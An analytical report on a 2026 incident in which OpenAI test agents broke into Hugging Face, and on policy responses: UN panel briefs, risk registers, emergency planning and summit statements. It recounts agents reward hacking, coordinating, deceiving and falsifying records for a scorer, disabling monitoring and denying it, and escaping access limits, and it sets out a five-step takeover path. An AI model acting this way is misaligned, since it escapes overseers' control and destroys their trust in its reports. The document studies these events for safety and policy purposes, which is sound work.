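The test, called ExploitGym, gives an agent a program with a known flaw. The agent has to use that flaw to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", which proves that it got in. By accident, an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into this way. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model. Those 198 are 22 per cent of the test, but they made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board.

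In July the obvious explanation was that the agents broke in to get the answers. Fortune (2026) reported that they had been looking for the answers in Hugging Face's datasets. It quoted Adrien Carreira, a Hugging Face employee, who said that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues about how they would be scored. Within hours of setting up the board, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read a paper about the test and inferred that an automated scorer would also check how they had obtained the flag, and would fail them for cheating. Most of their joint work then went into trying to fool the scorer.

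OpenAI's version of the scorer did not run that check, so the agents could have passed by submitting their flags, without breaking into another company.

At least 20 per cent of the agents in the sample also showed a clear interest in falsifying their own records, and about 7 per cent of the transcripts contain small, successful tests in which the agent ran a different command from the one recorded. In every case that Wijk and colleagues saw, the agent's stated aim was to fool the scorer rather than people. This is only partly reassuring, because a human investigator would read the same falsified transcript.

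AI researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking, meaning that a model gets a high score in a way its developers did not intend. In his essay *The Hugging Face Incident*, Scott Alexander describes the attack as a textbook case of an AI trying to succeed at its task by unintended means.

### Sixty-eight days

The alert that led OpenAI to discover its agents' attack came 68 days after the first note. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company had missed several signs and failed to act on others. Hugging Face had announced the break-in on 16 July, three days before the alert, and OpenAI publicly admitted its part on 21 July.

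The response to the 27 June alert is the most worrying of these failures. The monitoring tool worked, and the staff on call correctly linked the activity to the test and the message board, but they let the test continue. Better detection alone would not have fixed that. The team that had seen agents using the board in late May also did not get across what this meant to the people who handled the July outage.

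After the attack, OpenAI locked away the research model and delayed its largest training runs. It now requires automated monitoring of written reasoning whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools during reinforcement learning or testing. It is also training models to stop and report when a task is impossible, and to distrust instructions from agents that have no authority to give them. It has also set new rules for who can halt a run.

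OpenAI argues that precautions it already had would have made a large difference. It had switched off many safeguards so the test would show the models' full abilities. In a later experiment, models tried to compromise infrastructure more than 100 times less often when they ran with the instructions and software they use in ChatGPT. The company also found that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

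Both findings need some caution. OpenAI had improved its monitors using what it learned from the attack, so they may work better on this case than on the next one. A hundredfold reduction is also less reassuring with this many agents. If 1 in 100 of 20,000 agents would try to break out, the safeguards would cut the number from 200 to 2, and one agent was enough to start the July message board.

### Six days at OpenAI

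Most of what the public knows about the agents' behaviour comes from OpenAI or from people who worked with material OpenAI supplied. The three outside investigators spent six days at the company over three visits. They took no payment, but they used roughly $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models.

OpenAI set the dates the investigators could examine and agreed the questions. The agreed window began on 26 June, although Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) said they could look only at 7 to 13 July. Virtually all the transcripts they read date from 7 July or later, so they learned little first-hand about how the habit formed in May or about the agents' later intrusion into OpenAI's own network.

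The investigators also had to leave out how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, and whether the agents would have done anything worse in other circumstances. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, but the investigators stated that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

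The amount of text was a more unusual limit. There were about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of word fragments long, and no human team could have read them in six days. The investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These agents made mistakes, including missing a large amount of data for one chart, and tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. The investigators did not notice them lying but could not rule it out.

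They also admitted worrying that a harsh report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in. They said this had affected some judgement calls in the drafting, but they stood by their conclusions. To its credit, OpenAI twice invited them back to address gaps they had pointed out, and the number of transcripts they could read rose from about 285 to about 1,300.

### The panel's two reports

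The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs it with Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The panel's *Preliminary Report* (July 2026) describes its mandate as strictly scientific and non-political. The panel may inform policy but not prescribe it, and it does not cover military AI.

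That first report covered AI's benefits as well as its risks. Rudaw, a Kurdish news outlet, highlighted its warnings that there was no scientific guarantee that AI would remain under human control and that some systems had resisted attempts to shut them down. UN News (2026) highlighted its finding that the companies developing AI carry out many of the safety assessments themselves.

The brief from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI followed on 21 September, as world leaders gathered in New York. Its summary, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, presents the attack as one of the clearest real-world warnings so far of "one possible route" to loss of control, in which capable agents pursue goals that conflict with what people intend.

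The brief defines loss of control as a situation in which people cannot reliably "direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous AI system. Read literally, this covers the events at OpenAI. The agents had abandoned their assigned tasks, and the limits on their internet access had stopped working. People could still stop them, and did once they decided to, but failing to direct or constrain them is enough to meet the definition. Unlike the International AI Safety Report's definition, it does not require the loss to be permanent or hard to reverse.

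Bengio said that a misaligned goal, capability and a permissive environment, the three conditions in that report, "came together" in a real system. This is true but proves less than it seems to, because any incident of this kind would involve all three. Agents could hardly break into another company without an unwanted aim, the skill to pursue it and an opening. The statement doesn't establish how often the conditions will coincide in future, or at what level of capability.

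The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI gives no estimate in its brief of the probability or timing of severe loss of control, but it says this uncertainty is not evidence that AI systems will stay controllable. In its press release, the panel accepts that the "default interpretation and immediate lesson" is that OpenAI overlooked basic cybersecurity. It is more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

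The brief reports that some experts consider outcomes such as "human marginalisation or extinction" plausible, that others dismiss them as highly unlikely, and that no reliable estimate of their likelihood exists (quoted in Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026, *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*). The International AI Safety Report also pairs marginalisation with extinction.

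So a body created by the General Assembly has included extinction in a document about loss of control. This carries limited weight because the UN does not review or approve the panel's findings, and the brief makes no recommendations. It surveys how aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity handle dangerous systems through riskification, for example by reporting incidents and keeping several layers of safeguards. But the press release also suggests that AI safety may be becoming a matter of "collective security", the UN's traditional term for states acting together against threats to peace. If governments took that phrase seriously, their response would be quite different from an incident-reporting scheme.

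### How far towards a takeover?

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three outside investigators, drew a more alarming conclusion. Writing in a personal capacity at the end of August, she compared the attack with the reward hacks of six months earlier, when a single agent might edit a test so that it would pass. She wrote that, measured from those hacks, the attack felt "more than 50% of the way to full-blown AI takeover". In the podcast interview *Ajeya Cotra*, she said it might be the clearest warning shot we ever get. The reasons she gave in writing were that later groups of agents could hide better and that companies could cover up what they find.

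The figure is a distance, not a probability. Cotra was struck by how many agents had cooperated, how ambitious their projects were and how far they had gone to deceive the scorer. Another jump of the same size could, in Cotra's view, lead to a takeover by roughly this path:

1. Agents set up a hidden and lasting operation inside an AI company.
2. They compromise the security and monitoring systems that could expose it.
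3. They draw newer, more capable models into the group.
4. The company hands over so much work that the group controls the company and the models it builds next.
5. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those models, which makes it possible to seize power.

Cotra expected agents to be capable of the first step within about six months, which would be around the end of February 2027.

The summer's evidence on that step is mixed. The agents went largely unchecked for weeks and gained administrator access to a research cluster, but they ran inside tests that OpenAI had started and was paying for. A large share of the runs ended early on 12 July, for reasons the investigators could not establish. All the main coordinators of the attack that the investigators had identified were then gone, and activity fell sharply.

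There is also some evidence on the third step. Staff wiped the message board on 5 July, and agents had rebuilt one within about a day of the tests resuming. OpenAI notes that the research model behind them had trained during the weeks when the first board existed, and that unauthorised communication became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the model. The behaviour therefore continued after the board was deleted, and was probably in the model's weights by then. A company that trains its next model on the records of a misbehaving one could pass the behaviour on without noticing, even if no agent planned it.

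The attack provides no evidence about the last two steps, and the odds of completing the whole path depend heavily on them. If each of the five steps had a 50 per cent chance once the previous one had happened, the whole path would have about a 3 per cent chance. At 90 per cent each, it would have a 59 per cent chance. Nobody has measurements that could rule out either figure.

*What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*, from the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, offers a more cautious scale, with six warning levels from normal operation to a "fundamental compromise of control mechanisms". The attack was some way short of the top level. OpenAI's controls failed one after another, but Hugging Face, with no warning from OpenAI, shut the agents out within about three days of the first intrusion.

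For most of the ten weeks, nobody was seriously trying to stop the agents, which may be the strongest reason to doubt that they were more than halfway to a takeover. The attack shows that agents can do a great deal while people aren't paying attention, but it gives much less evidence about whether they could hold out against a company that had noticed them and was determined to remove them. *'Warning shots' for AI*, from the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, says that theoretical arguments are coming true and that loss of control could cause a global catastrophe within one to ten years. For that to happen, future agents would have to do well against real opposition, and the agents in this attack faced little.

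### The company rather than the machine

Jason Tucker, Virginia Dignum and Petter Ericson think the panel misread the event. In their view, nothing went technically wrong with the agents. OpenAI gave them a fixed goal, removed the legitimate ways to reach it and left the rules weak or unenforced, so harmful shortcuts became the logical route. They argue that calling this "loss of control" shifts the blame from the people who built and ran the system to the system itself, and also advertises how powerful the product is.

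The security facts support their view. Recorded Future found that the techniques were largely familiar from human-led attacks. Saxe, an outside expert quoted by Scientific American, called the attack an inflection point for AI safety but thought better planning could have limited it. OpenAI ran powerful models with reduced safeguards, gave them impossible tasks, and let the test continue after an alert.

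Tucker and colleagues also object to the panel's language. The brief explains that words such as "goal" and "cheat" are shorthand for observable behaviour, but then describes agents as willingly making a "sacrifice" for their group. They argue that an agent's written reasoning is only text that is plausible given its training data and the situation, and reveals no intention. That warning is useful here because GPT-5.6 Sol agents selected and summarised many of the most vivid anecdotes. But for safety, whether the text expresses an intention matters less than whether it predicts what the agent does next, and when one agent posted "GO", another did attack.

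The claim that nothing went wrong with the agents is harder to accept. ExploitGym's instructions limited them to the intended flaw, and before attacking Hugging Face, many wrote that doing so was outside their task. OpenAI had rewarded the agents for success, and they pursued it against their instructions. A gap between what developers reward and what they intend is a standard cause of misalignment, so the critics are partly describing misalignment, though they reject the word.

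Their more important disagreement with the panel is about the remedy. They argue that holding companies liable is reason enough to act and does not depend on contested claims about catastrophe. The brief raises three problems with liability: proving what caused the harm, deciding what counts as reasonable care, and recovering losses too large for one company to pay. These look manageable for an attack like the one on Hugging Face, since everybody knows whose agents did it. The last problem is decisive for the worst outcomes, because nobody could collect damages after human extinction. Liability could still make a company more careful if it expects to be held liable for smaller accidents.

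The panel had faced similar criticism before the brief. In *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, Salvaggio (2026) compared the panel's definition of AI with earlier official ones. In 2019 the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, described AI systems as working towards "human-defined objectives". The panel's July 2026 definition describes machine systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio suggests the UN's climate panel as a model, because it stays scientific while repeatedly attributing global warming to human activity.

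Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* that the panel had not explained how it secures or demonstrates its independence. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, then reported close links between the panel and donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic. It is hard to know how such links would influence the panel, because an investor might prefer a reassuring brief, while a donor who gave money out of fear of AI might prefer a frightening one. The links are a reason to check the panel's claims against the underlying reports, which support the panel on the main facts of the attack.

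### What would separate the two readings

The two sides agree on most of what happened but differ over what would happen at a careful company. If the cause was poor security and badly designed tests, the behaviour should largely disappear once a company fixes them. If training gives models a lasting tendency to use forbidden means to succeed, the behaviour should keep appearing in other tasks and behind better defences, and become harder to catch as models improve.

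Other disclosures in 2026 show that the attack was not a one-off:

- By 16 October, OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (October 2026). The newsletter *AI 185 Preference Cascade* describes an earlier "Wiki Incident" that the company had decided not to disclose.
- In June, an OpenAI agent breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurer. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026) reports that the government did not hear of it until September. The prime minister called the direct effects minor and the incident "completely unacceptable".
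- In *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had taken unintended actions on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases it had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal, but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

These cases weaken the idea that one badly designed test explains everything. They don't settle the argument, because both companies use similar training methods and both gave agents access to the live internet. A critic can blame carelessness in the industry for the same cases that the panel attributes to a flaw in how the industry trains its models.

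Researchers could learn more by putting the same model in a simulated network with the same weaknesses and changing one thing at a time. In one version, every task would be solvable, and in another, the agent could report a broken task without penalty. If the break-ins stopped in both, the critics would be largely right, but if agents still broke out when they had an honest way to finish, poor test design could not be the main explanation.

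It would also help to run this experiment on copies of the model saved at different stages of training. OpenAI's finding that forbidden probing and communication increased during training is already some evidence for the panel's reading, although the company has published it only for a run that contributed to this one model. Researchers could also look for deception aimed at people when no scorer is involved, and there is at least one possible example. On 20 October, OpenAI described two cases in which agents had treated routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, and one of them then falsely denied it. ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) reports that the company thought this might be harmless over-persistence but had no satisfying explanation.

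At present only OpenAI could carry out these experiments on the model that led the attack. The outside investigators could read the model's transcripts but not run it. OpenAI told them that its own researchers couldn't run it either, because the company had encrypted the model and restricted access to it after the attack. That precaution was sensible, but it prevents researchers from studying the best evidence about why the agents attacked.

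## National risk registers and emergency planning

Researchers may argue for years about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, but governments have to decide sooner whether to plan for something worse. Many governments keep a national risk register, which lists the disasters officials think the country should prepare for. A listing is stronger evidence of official concern than a mention in a scientific report, because officials score each listed danger and make a department responsible for it.

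### How a register scores a disaster

The UK Government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026) is the public version of a classified assessment. For each risk, the responsible department writes a "reasonable worst-case scenario". The UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines this as the worst plausible version of the risk, leaving out highly unlikely extremes.

Officials then place the scenario in one of five likelihood bands, from below 0.2 per cent to above 25 per cent. They estimate the chance over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for malicious acts, because malicious threats change faster. They also score the scenario's impact from 1 to 5, based on the most severe effects across seven areas, such as human welfare and essential services. Experts from inside and outside government challenge the results.

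The future pandemic scenario in the UK's National Risk Register assumes that half the population falls ill. It has a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent and the top impact score, "catastrophic". A cyberattack on data centres has the same likelihood rating but a "moderate" impact, which means up to 200 deaths and costs in the hundreds of millions of pounds, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*.

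### Why loss of control fits badly

Officials need evidence to write a scenario. Guidance on the method, published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), calls for a "challenging yet plausible" scenario based on background information, and lists a lack of evidence among the obstacles to assessing a risk. Nobody has seen a severe loss of control, so any estimate of its likelihood would be partly a guess. This alone shouldn't keep it off the register, since the register includes a pandemic caused by a pathogen that nobody has identified yet. But officials can base their pandemic scenario on the many pandemics that have already happened.

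Leaving out the extremes is a bigger problem. Suppose officials see a 10 per cent chance that an escaped agent will disrupt hospitals for a week, and a 0.1 per cent chance that one will cause a disaster from which the country never recovers. They would exclude the second case as a highly unlikely extreme and use the hospital scenario as the reasonable worst case. Planners would then prepare for a week of disruption, and the register would omit the danger that worries people most.

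Officials could list the worse case separately, but the likelihood and impact scales would hide most of what makes it different. It would fall into the lowest likelihood band, which covers both a one-in-a-thousand chance and a one-in-a-billion chance. It would score 5 for impact, the same as a national power outage. Like California's legal threshold, the impact scale doesn't distinguish a disaster with natural limits, such as a flood, from one without them.

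It is also unclear which assessment period to use. The five-year period for non-malicious risks seems to apply, because an agent that acts against its operators' wishes is not a malicious person. But officials use two years for malicious threats because those change quickly, and AI does too. The choice can change the score, since a 0.4 per cent annual chance comes to about 0.8 per cent over two years and 2 per cent over five, which are in different bands.

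Britain partly gets around such problems by preparing for consequences that many disasters share. A hospital with a backup generator can cope with a power cut whether a storm or a rogue agent caused it. This approach is sensible and would help with the milder forms of loss of control. It would help less if the agent were still active, because the agent, unlike a storm, could target the generators.

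### Britain's lists

In February 2026, a parliamentarian asked whether the next register would include AI loss-of-control scenarios. In *Artificial Intelligence*, the Cabinet Office minister Jarvis (2026) did not answer yes or no. He replied that the 2025 register referred to AI as a "chronic" risk, meaning a long-term challenge rather than a sudden emergency, and that the science department had its own AI Risk Register, which included loss-of-control scenarios.

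The 2026 edition of the UK's public risk register came out on 14 July, two days before Hugging Face disclosed the attack on its servers. It has 95 risks and scenarios. The UK Government's guide describes the most significant ones and those added that year, and loss of control is not among them. Jarvis's answer suggests that the 2025 edition had no entry for it, so the public register almost certainly still has none. The classified version might have one, because the government leaves some highly sensitive subjects out of the public register.

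The guide mentions AI mostly as a tool for attackers. According to the guide, AI can automate cyberattacks, speed them up and make them possible for less skilled people. In the new scenario for an attack on the water supply, a "malicious actor" gets into a company's systems. The register therefore covers the misuse of AI, but it has no separate entry for an AI agent that does the same damage without a malicious person behind it.

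The UK Government's *Chronic Risks Analysis* (July 2025), a companion document, covers AI as one of 26 long-term risks. It does not score them, on the grounds that estimates of probability and impact work less well for enduring problems. It therefore seems a more promising place for loss of control, which nobody can quantify.

But its chapter on AI does not name loss of control either. The chapter focuses on the most advanced models and discusses bias, fraud, disinformation, job losses and an arms race between countries. It warns that AI might help people design biological weapons. It comes closest to loss of control when it remarks that AI could advance faster than safety measures. The document also advises organisations that use it for planning exercises to avoid "overly utopian or dystopian perspectives". This is good advice for running a workshop, but it would tend to steer people away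 from the worst outcomes.

Classifying AI only as a chronic risk is questionable. Growing dependence on AI is a chronic problem, but an AI agent that breaks into a hospital network is an emergency that starts on a particular day. Officials could treat AI as both, as they already do with other subjects. Climate change, for instance, is classified as a chronic risk, while the heatwaves it makes more likely have an entry in the main register.

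Loss of control is therefore now on an official British list, but only a departmental one. Jarvis did not describe the scenarios on the list, say how likely the department thinks they are, or explain what anyone has to do about them.

### The United States

The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act, which Congress passed in December 2022 as part of a defence bill, requires the Department of Homeland Security and the Federal Emergency Management Agency to coordinate an assessment of global catastrophic and existential risks. It defines existential risk as the potential for an outcome that would result in human extinction.

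A 2024 assessment by the research organisation RAND covered six hazards: AI, nuclear war, severe pandemics, sudden climate change, asteroid and comet impacts, and supervolcanoes. RAND emphasised that AI could make other catastrophes worse, but also raised the possibility of "human disempowerment", which overlaps with loss of control.

The United States has made human extinction a subject for emergency planners, whereas Britain's method tends to exclude it. The US act imposes duties on government agencies but not on AI companies.

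### Britain's plans since the summer

The British government has started to prepare for rogue agents without waiting for the next register. On 7 September, the AI minister, Narayan, told Parliament about the summer's incidents, one of which had happened at the government's own AI Security Institute (*Artificial intelligence update*, 2026). The government had committed £115 million to two programmes, one on AI and biosecurity and one to build a capability for responding to incidents involving AI agents. Narayan did not say how the programmes would split the money.

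He explained the incidents mostly in terms of security. All of them began in testing or development, and he thought existing good practice and comprehensive monitoring would almost certainly have prevented them. He added that the affected organisations had all met their countries' cybersecurity standards. Ordinary precautions by the victims had not been enough, so preventing such incidents depends heavily on the companies that run the agents.

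A month later, the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) named "AI loss of control risk", describing it as autonomous AI systems evading human oversight. The government said it would explore using its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to protect hospitals and utilities from this risk, and look at how organisations could report near misses. It also warned that a major incident with AI agents could unfold faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are used to. The announcement did not mention humanity's survival.

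A response team also needs the authority to act. In September 2025 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, concluded that the government "does not have the necessary powers to intervene in a crisis", according to Whittaker's *Preparing for AI Emergencies*. If that is still true, officials may need a company's cooperation to shut down its agents.

### When to declare an emergency

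RAND studied emergency planning specifically for loss of control a year before the summer's attacks. In *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025) found that governments and companies had no common definition of loss of control, no agreement on the best warning signs, and no clear threshold for triggering an emergency response. They recommended agreeing on a definition, running regular exercises, and considering mandatory reporting. They warned that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

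The lack of a threshold could cause long delays. In June, OpenAI's staff correctly traced a security alert to their agents but let the test continue. A government that received the same alert would have had no rule for deciding whether it was a software problem or a national emergency.

The Institute for Security and Technology ran two exercises simulating a loss of control, which showed that policymakers knew little about what one could involve. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, then adapted a method that intelligence agencies use to warn of attacks. Analysts watch for seven indicators: scheming, manipulation, deception, self-preservation, unauthorised acquisition of resources, goals that generalise badly from training, and gradual drift in behaviour. What they find determines a warning level:

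| Level | What analysts see |
|---|---|
| 0 | No indicators anywhere |
| 1 | Indicators only in research or controlled tests |
| 2 | Isolated incidents in real use, or several research findings that point to the same indicator |
| 3 | Consistent patterns across several real uses |
| 4 | Widespread incidents, three or more indicators in one case, strategic concealment, measurable harm |
| 5 | Control mechanisms fundamentally compromised, corrections ineffective, harm at scale |

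The Hugging Face attack is hard to place on this scale. It began in a controlled test, which suggests level 1, but the agents acquired resources without permission, deceived a scorer and broke into a real company, which looks more like level 4. The scale combines where an incident happens with how serious it is, and an incident that begins in a controlled test can still be serious. Separate scores for setting and severity would probably work better.

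Tkeshelashvili and colleagues argue that even a 5 per cent chance of the worst case should make loss of control a national security priority. On the British risk matrix, a catastrophic event with a 5 per cent chance of happening within five years would fall in the same square as a pandemic. They do not claim that 5 per cent is the right figure, and a sceptic who thinks the chance is one in a million would have no reason to accept their conclusion.

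Warning levels also depend on someone noticing the signs. Verma (2026) argues in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* that companies have moved quickly since the summer to lock down their systems, but the ability to detect loss of control has not kept pace with AI's capabilities.

### Costly or impossible to recover

Emergency plans also have to cover what happens after control is lost. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) starts from the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible, and treats the two cases differently. A government needs a response plan for cases where recovery is possible, but only work done beforehand can help where it is not.

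Costly cases fall into two further groups, accidental and adversarial. In an accidental case, no AI system is working against the response. Trading agents might, for example, react to one another faster than people can follow. Gruetzemacher recommends automatic circuit-breakers for these cases, like the rules that halt a stock market when prices fall too fast. In an adversarial case, an AI system works against the response, so officials need a series of increasingly drastic steps. They might begin by isolating a few machines, then shut down networks and data centres, and finally turn off the power supply, accepting catastrophic damage to prevent an existential catastrophe.

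After containing the system, they would have to remove it before switching everything back on. Otherwise, a hidden copy could start the emergency again.

Circuit breakers are the more practical half because companies and governments can install them now, but they suit some accidents better than others. Gruetzemacher also counts society's overdependence on AI as an accidental case, and suddenly cutting off a system that everyone depends on could itself be a disaster.

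Gruetzemacher leaves detection and verification aside, and suggests that the response should still work if both function poorly. That is difficult to accept for a measure as destructive as turning off the power. If 1 in 1,000 serious AI incidents required it, and officials had a test that was right 99 per cent of the time, about ten out of eleven alarms would be false, and a government that knew this would hesitate, possibly for too long.

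Where recovery from a loss of control would be impossible, Gruetzemacher proposes physical changes that would make it possible, though still costly. Power stations could have shutdown controls that only a person on site can operate, and autonomous machines could require authorisation that software cannot forge. Food and medicine supplies that would last through a long shutdown would also make leaders more willing to order one. Much of this would be useful in a war or solar storm too, so a government could justify the cost without agreeing on the probability of an AI takeover. Gruetzemacher's stated aim is to reduce existential risk, but most of the measures would fit in an ordinary resilience budget.

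### Three hundred incidents in a month

Planners want data as well as scenarios. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience runs a Loss of Control Observatory with funding from the AI Security Institute. The observatory recorded more than 300 incidents in July 2026, almost twice as many as in June, according to The News International's *AI 'loss of control' cases nearly double in a month* (2026).

The observatory relies on reports that users post on X. *Scheming in the wild* (2026) describes its method of collecting public transcripts and looking for clear evidence of "scheming", the covert pursuit of misaligned goals. The observatory also counts behaviour that resembles scheming, might lead to it or could help explain it. It treats several reports of the same event as one incident.

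This approach finds cases that companies have not disclosed, but the monthly total is hard to interpret. It can rise because models behave worse, because more people use agents, or because more people post about them. The Hugging Face attack became public in mid-July, which may well have prompted users to look for misbehaviour and report it. Nobody can turn the total into a rate without knowing how many tasks agents carried out.

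The total number of reports could also fall because models got better at hiding their actions, since users can only report deception that they notice.

Monitors also differ in what they count. The OECD's automated incident monitor has a single entry, *Record Surge in AI Loss of Control Incidents Raises Safety Concerns* (2026), for the news of the observatory's July figures, which covered three hundred incidents in the observatory's own database.

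Even a perfect count of AI incidents might not measure the danger Gruetzemacher is planning for. *The Loss of Control Playbook* grades events by severity and by persistence, meaning how hard it is to interrupt the harm. An agent that lies about finishing a task usually scores low on both. Seismologists can estimate how often large earthquakes happen from the number of small ones, because the number falls about tenfold with each step in magnitude. No one has shown that AI incidents follow a similar pattern, and they may not, since a catastrophe would require a system to defeat people trying hard to stop it.

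Small incidents are still useful evidence of how models tend to behave. They show that models deceive users and ignore instructions in ordinary work as well as in laboratories. They would be better evidence about the risk of catastrophe if the observatory also tracked how long each incident lasted, whether the model resisted correction, and how much effort it took to stop. A steady rise in those figures would be more worrying than a rise in the total number of incidents.

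The most informative cases probably happen inside AI companies, where no user can post about them. The observatory wants companies to monitor and disclose serious incidents (The News International, *AI loss of control incidents hit record high*, 2026). American state laws will not produce many of these reports because, according to Fischer and Presta's *AI Goes Off Script* (2026), no breakout so far has clearly met the laws' definition of a reportable incident.

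## Statements between governments on keeping AI under human control

An AI agent that copies itself onto rented servers may reach another country before officials in either country know about it. In Palisade's demonstration, a model got from Canada to India in under three hours. National registers and laws cover only part of such an event. Since 2023, governments have also issued joint statements about AI. These are short and not legally binding, so their value depends on what they commit governments to and who agreed to them.

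### Bletchley and Seoul

The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, issued the first statement at the AI Safety Summit (2023), held at Bletchley Park. They recognised intentional misuse and "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent" as two sources of substantial risk from the most advanced AI. They gave no example of an issue of control. They were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, the usual subjects of the misuse framing, and saw potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but did not specify who would be harmed.

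*The Bletchley Declaration on AI Safety*, a forum post from the day the declaration was released, graded the declaration's wording "maybe B+" and noted that it did not mention an AI takeover or the death of everyone. The post gave more praise to the list of countries.

Six months later, ministers from 27 countries and an EU representative were much more specific in the AI Seoul Summit's *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024). They recognised that severe risks could come from a model's "capability or propensity to evade human oversight". A model might do this by getting around safeguards, by manipulation and deception, or by "autonomous replication and adaptation" without explicit human approval. ARC Evals, a small research group, had proposed that last term only the year before.

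The Seoul wording was broader than most company policies of the time because it included propensity as well as capability. But its condition about approval makes it narrower in one way: read strictly, it excludes cases where a criminal tells an agent to spread, even if nobody can recall the copies afterwards.

The ministers also planned to identify thresholds at which such risks would be severe, and hoped to have proposals ready before the next summit, in France. The day before the ministers' statement, 16 AI companies had promised to share how they assess risks, including which ones they consider "intolerable". According to eNCA's *Govts, tech firms vow to cooperate against AI risks at Seoul summit*, they promised not to deploy a system if they could not keep its risks below the level they had set. But each company chose its own limits and could change them, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google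 DeepMind later did.

China attended the ministers' meetings but did not join their statement, according to MLex's *Nations commit to defining severe AI risk thresholds at Seoul summit* (2024). Only ten countries and the EU supported the shorter declaration that leaders agreed at the AI Seoul Summit (2024), and China was not among them.

### Paris and New Delhi

The thresholds were due by February 2025, when the AI Action Summit (2025) met in Paris, but the summit's statement contains none. It also does not mention human control, human oversight or models that copy themselves. The signatories praise the Bletchley and Seoul summits but only "note the voluntary commitments launched there", which in diplomatic language falls short of endorsing them. The only AI danger they specifically promise to keep addressing is the threat to "information integrity", which mainly means disinformation.

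China signed the Paris statement, but the United States and Britain refused to, according to Business Standard (2025). The statement did not cover loss of control, so their refusal is little evidence of their views on it.

The declaration from the AI Impact Summit (2026) in New Delhi has the widest support of any such statement, with more than 80 countries backing it, including the United States, China, Russia and Britain. It came out 18 days after the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, which had a section on loss of control. The declaration uses the word "voluntary" ten times but never mentions "risk" or "safety". It uses "replication" to mean copying successful AI projects from one region to another, not AI systems copying themselves.

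Dawn's *Global summit calls for ‘secure, trustworthy and robust AI’* (2026) reported criticism that the summit's statement was too generic to protect the public. Less than five months before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) welcomed the summit as a decisive shift in focus from theoretical hazards to spreading AI's benefits.

| Text | United States | China | What it contains on losing control |
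|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Agreed | Agreed | "Unintended issues of control" |
| Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Agreed | Did not join | Evading oversight, deception, autonomous replication |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Agreed | Nothing |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Agreed | Agreed | Nothing |

China did not join the only text that describes loss of control in any detail. Four texts are too few to show that the two powers can agree only on vague language, and the hosts also influenced what went into them. Britain and South Korea organised summits about safety, whereas France and India were more interested in access to AI and its economic benefits.

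### China's own framework

China did not join the Seoul statement, but in September 2024 a Chinese national standards committee published the AI Safety Governance Framework, which lists the danger of AI becoming uncontrollable. The framework describes systems that might acquire outside resources, copy themselves and try to seize control from people. The description is close to what the Seoul ministers had written four months earlier, though arguably more dramatic.

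A second version, published a year later, made preventing loss of control one of the framework's principles and linked it to human survival, which goes further than any of the four summit texts. However, the framework is guidance rather than law, and its wording was chosen by a technical committee, so it commits China's leaders to much less than a treaty would.

### The dialogue and the incident channel

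Xi Jinping visited the White House in September 2026. The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that Xi urged safeguards on AI while President Trump resisted curbs. Roytburg's *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (2026) reported that officials had nevertheless been discussing the subject in private.

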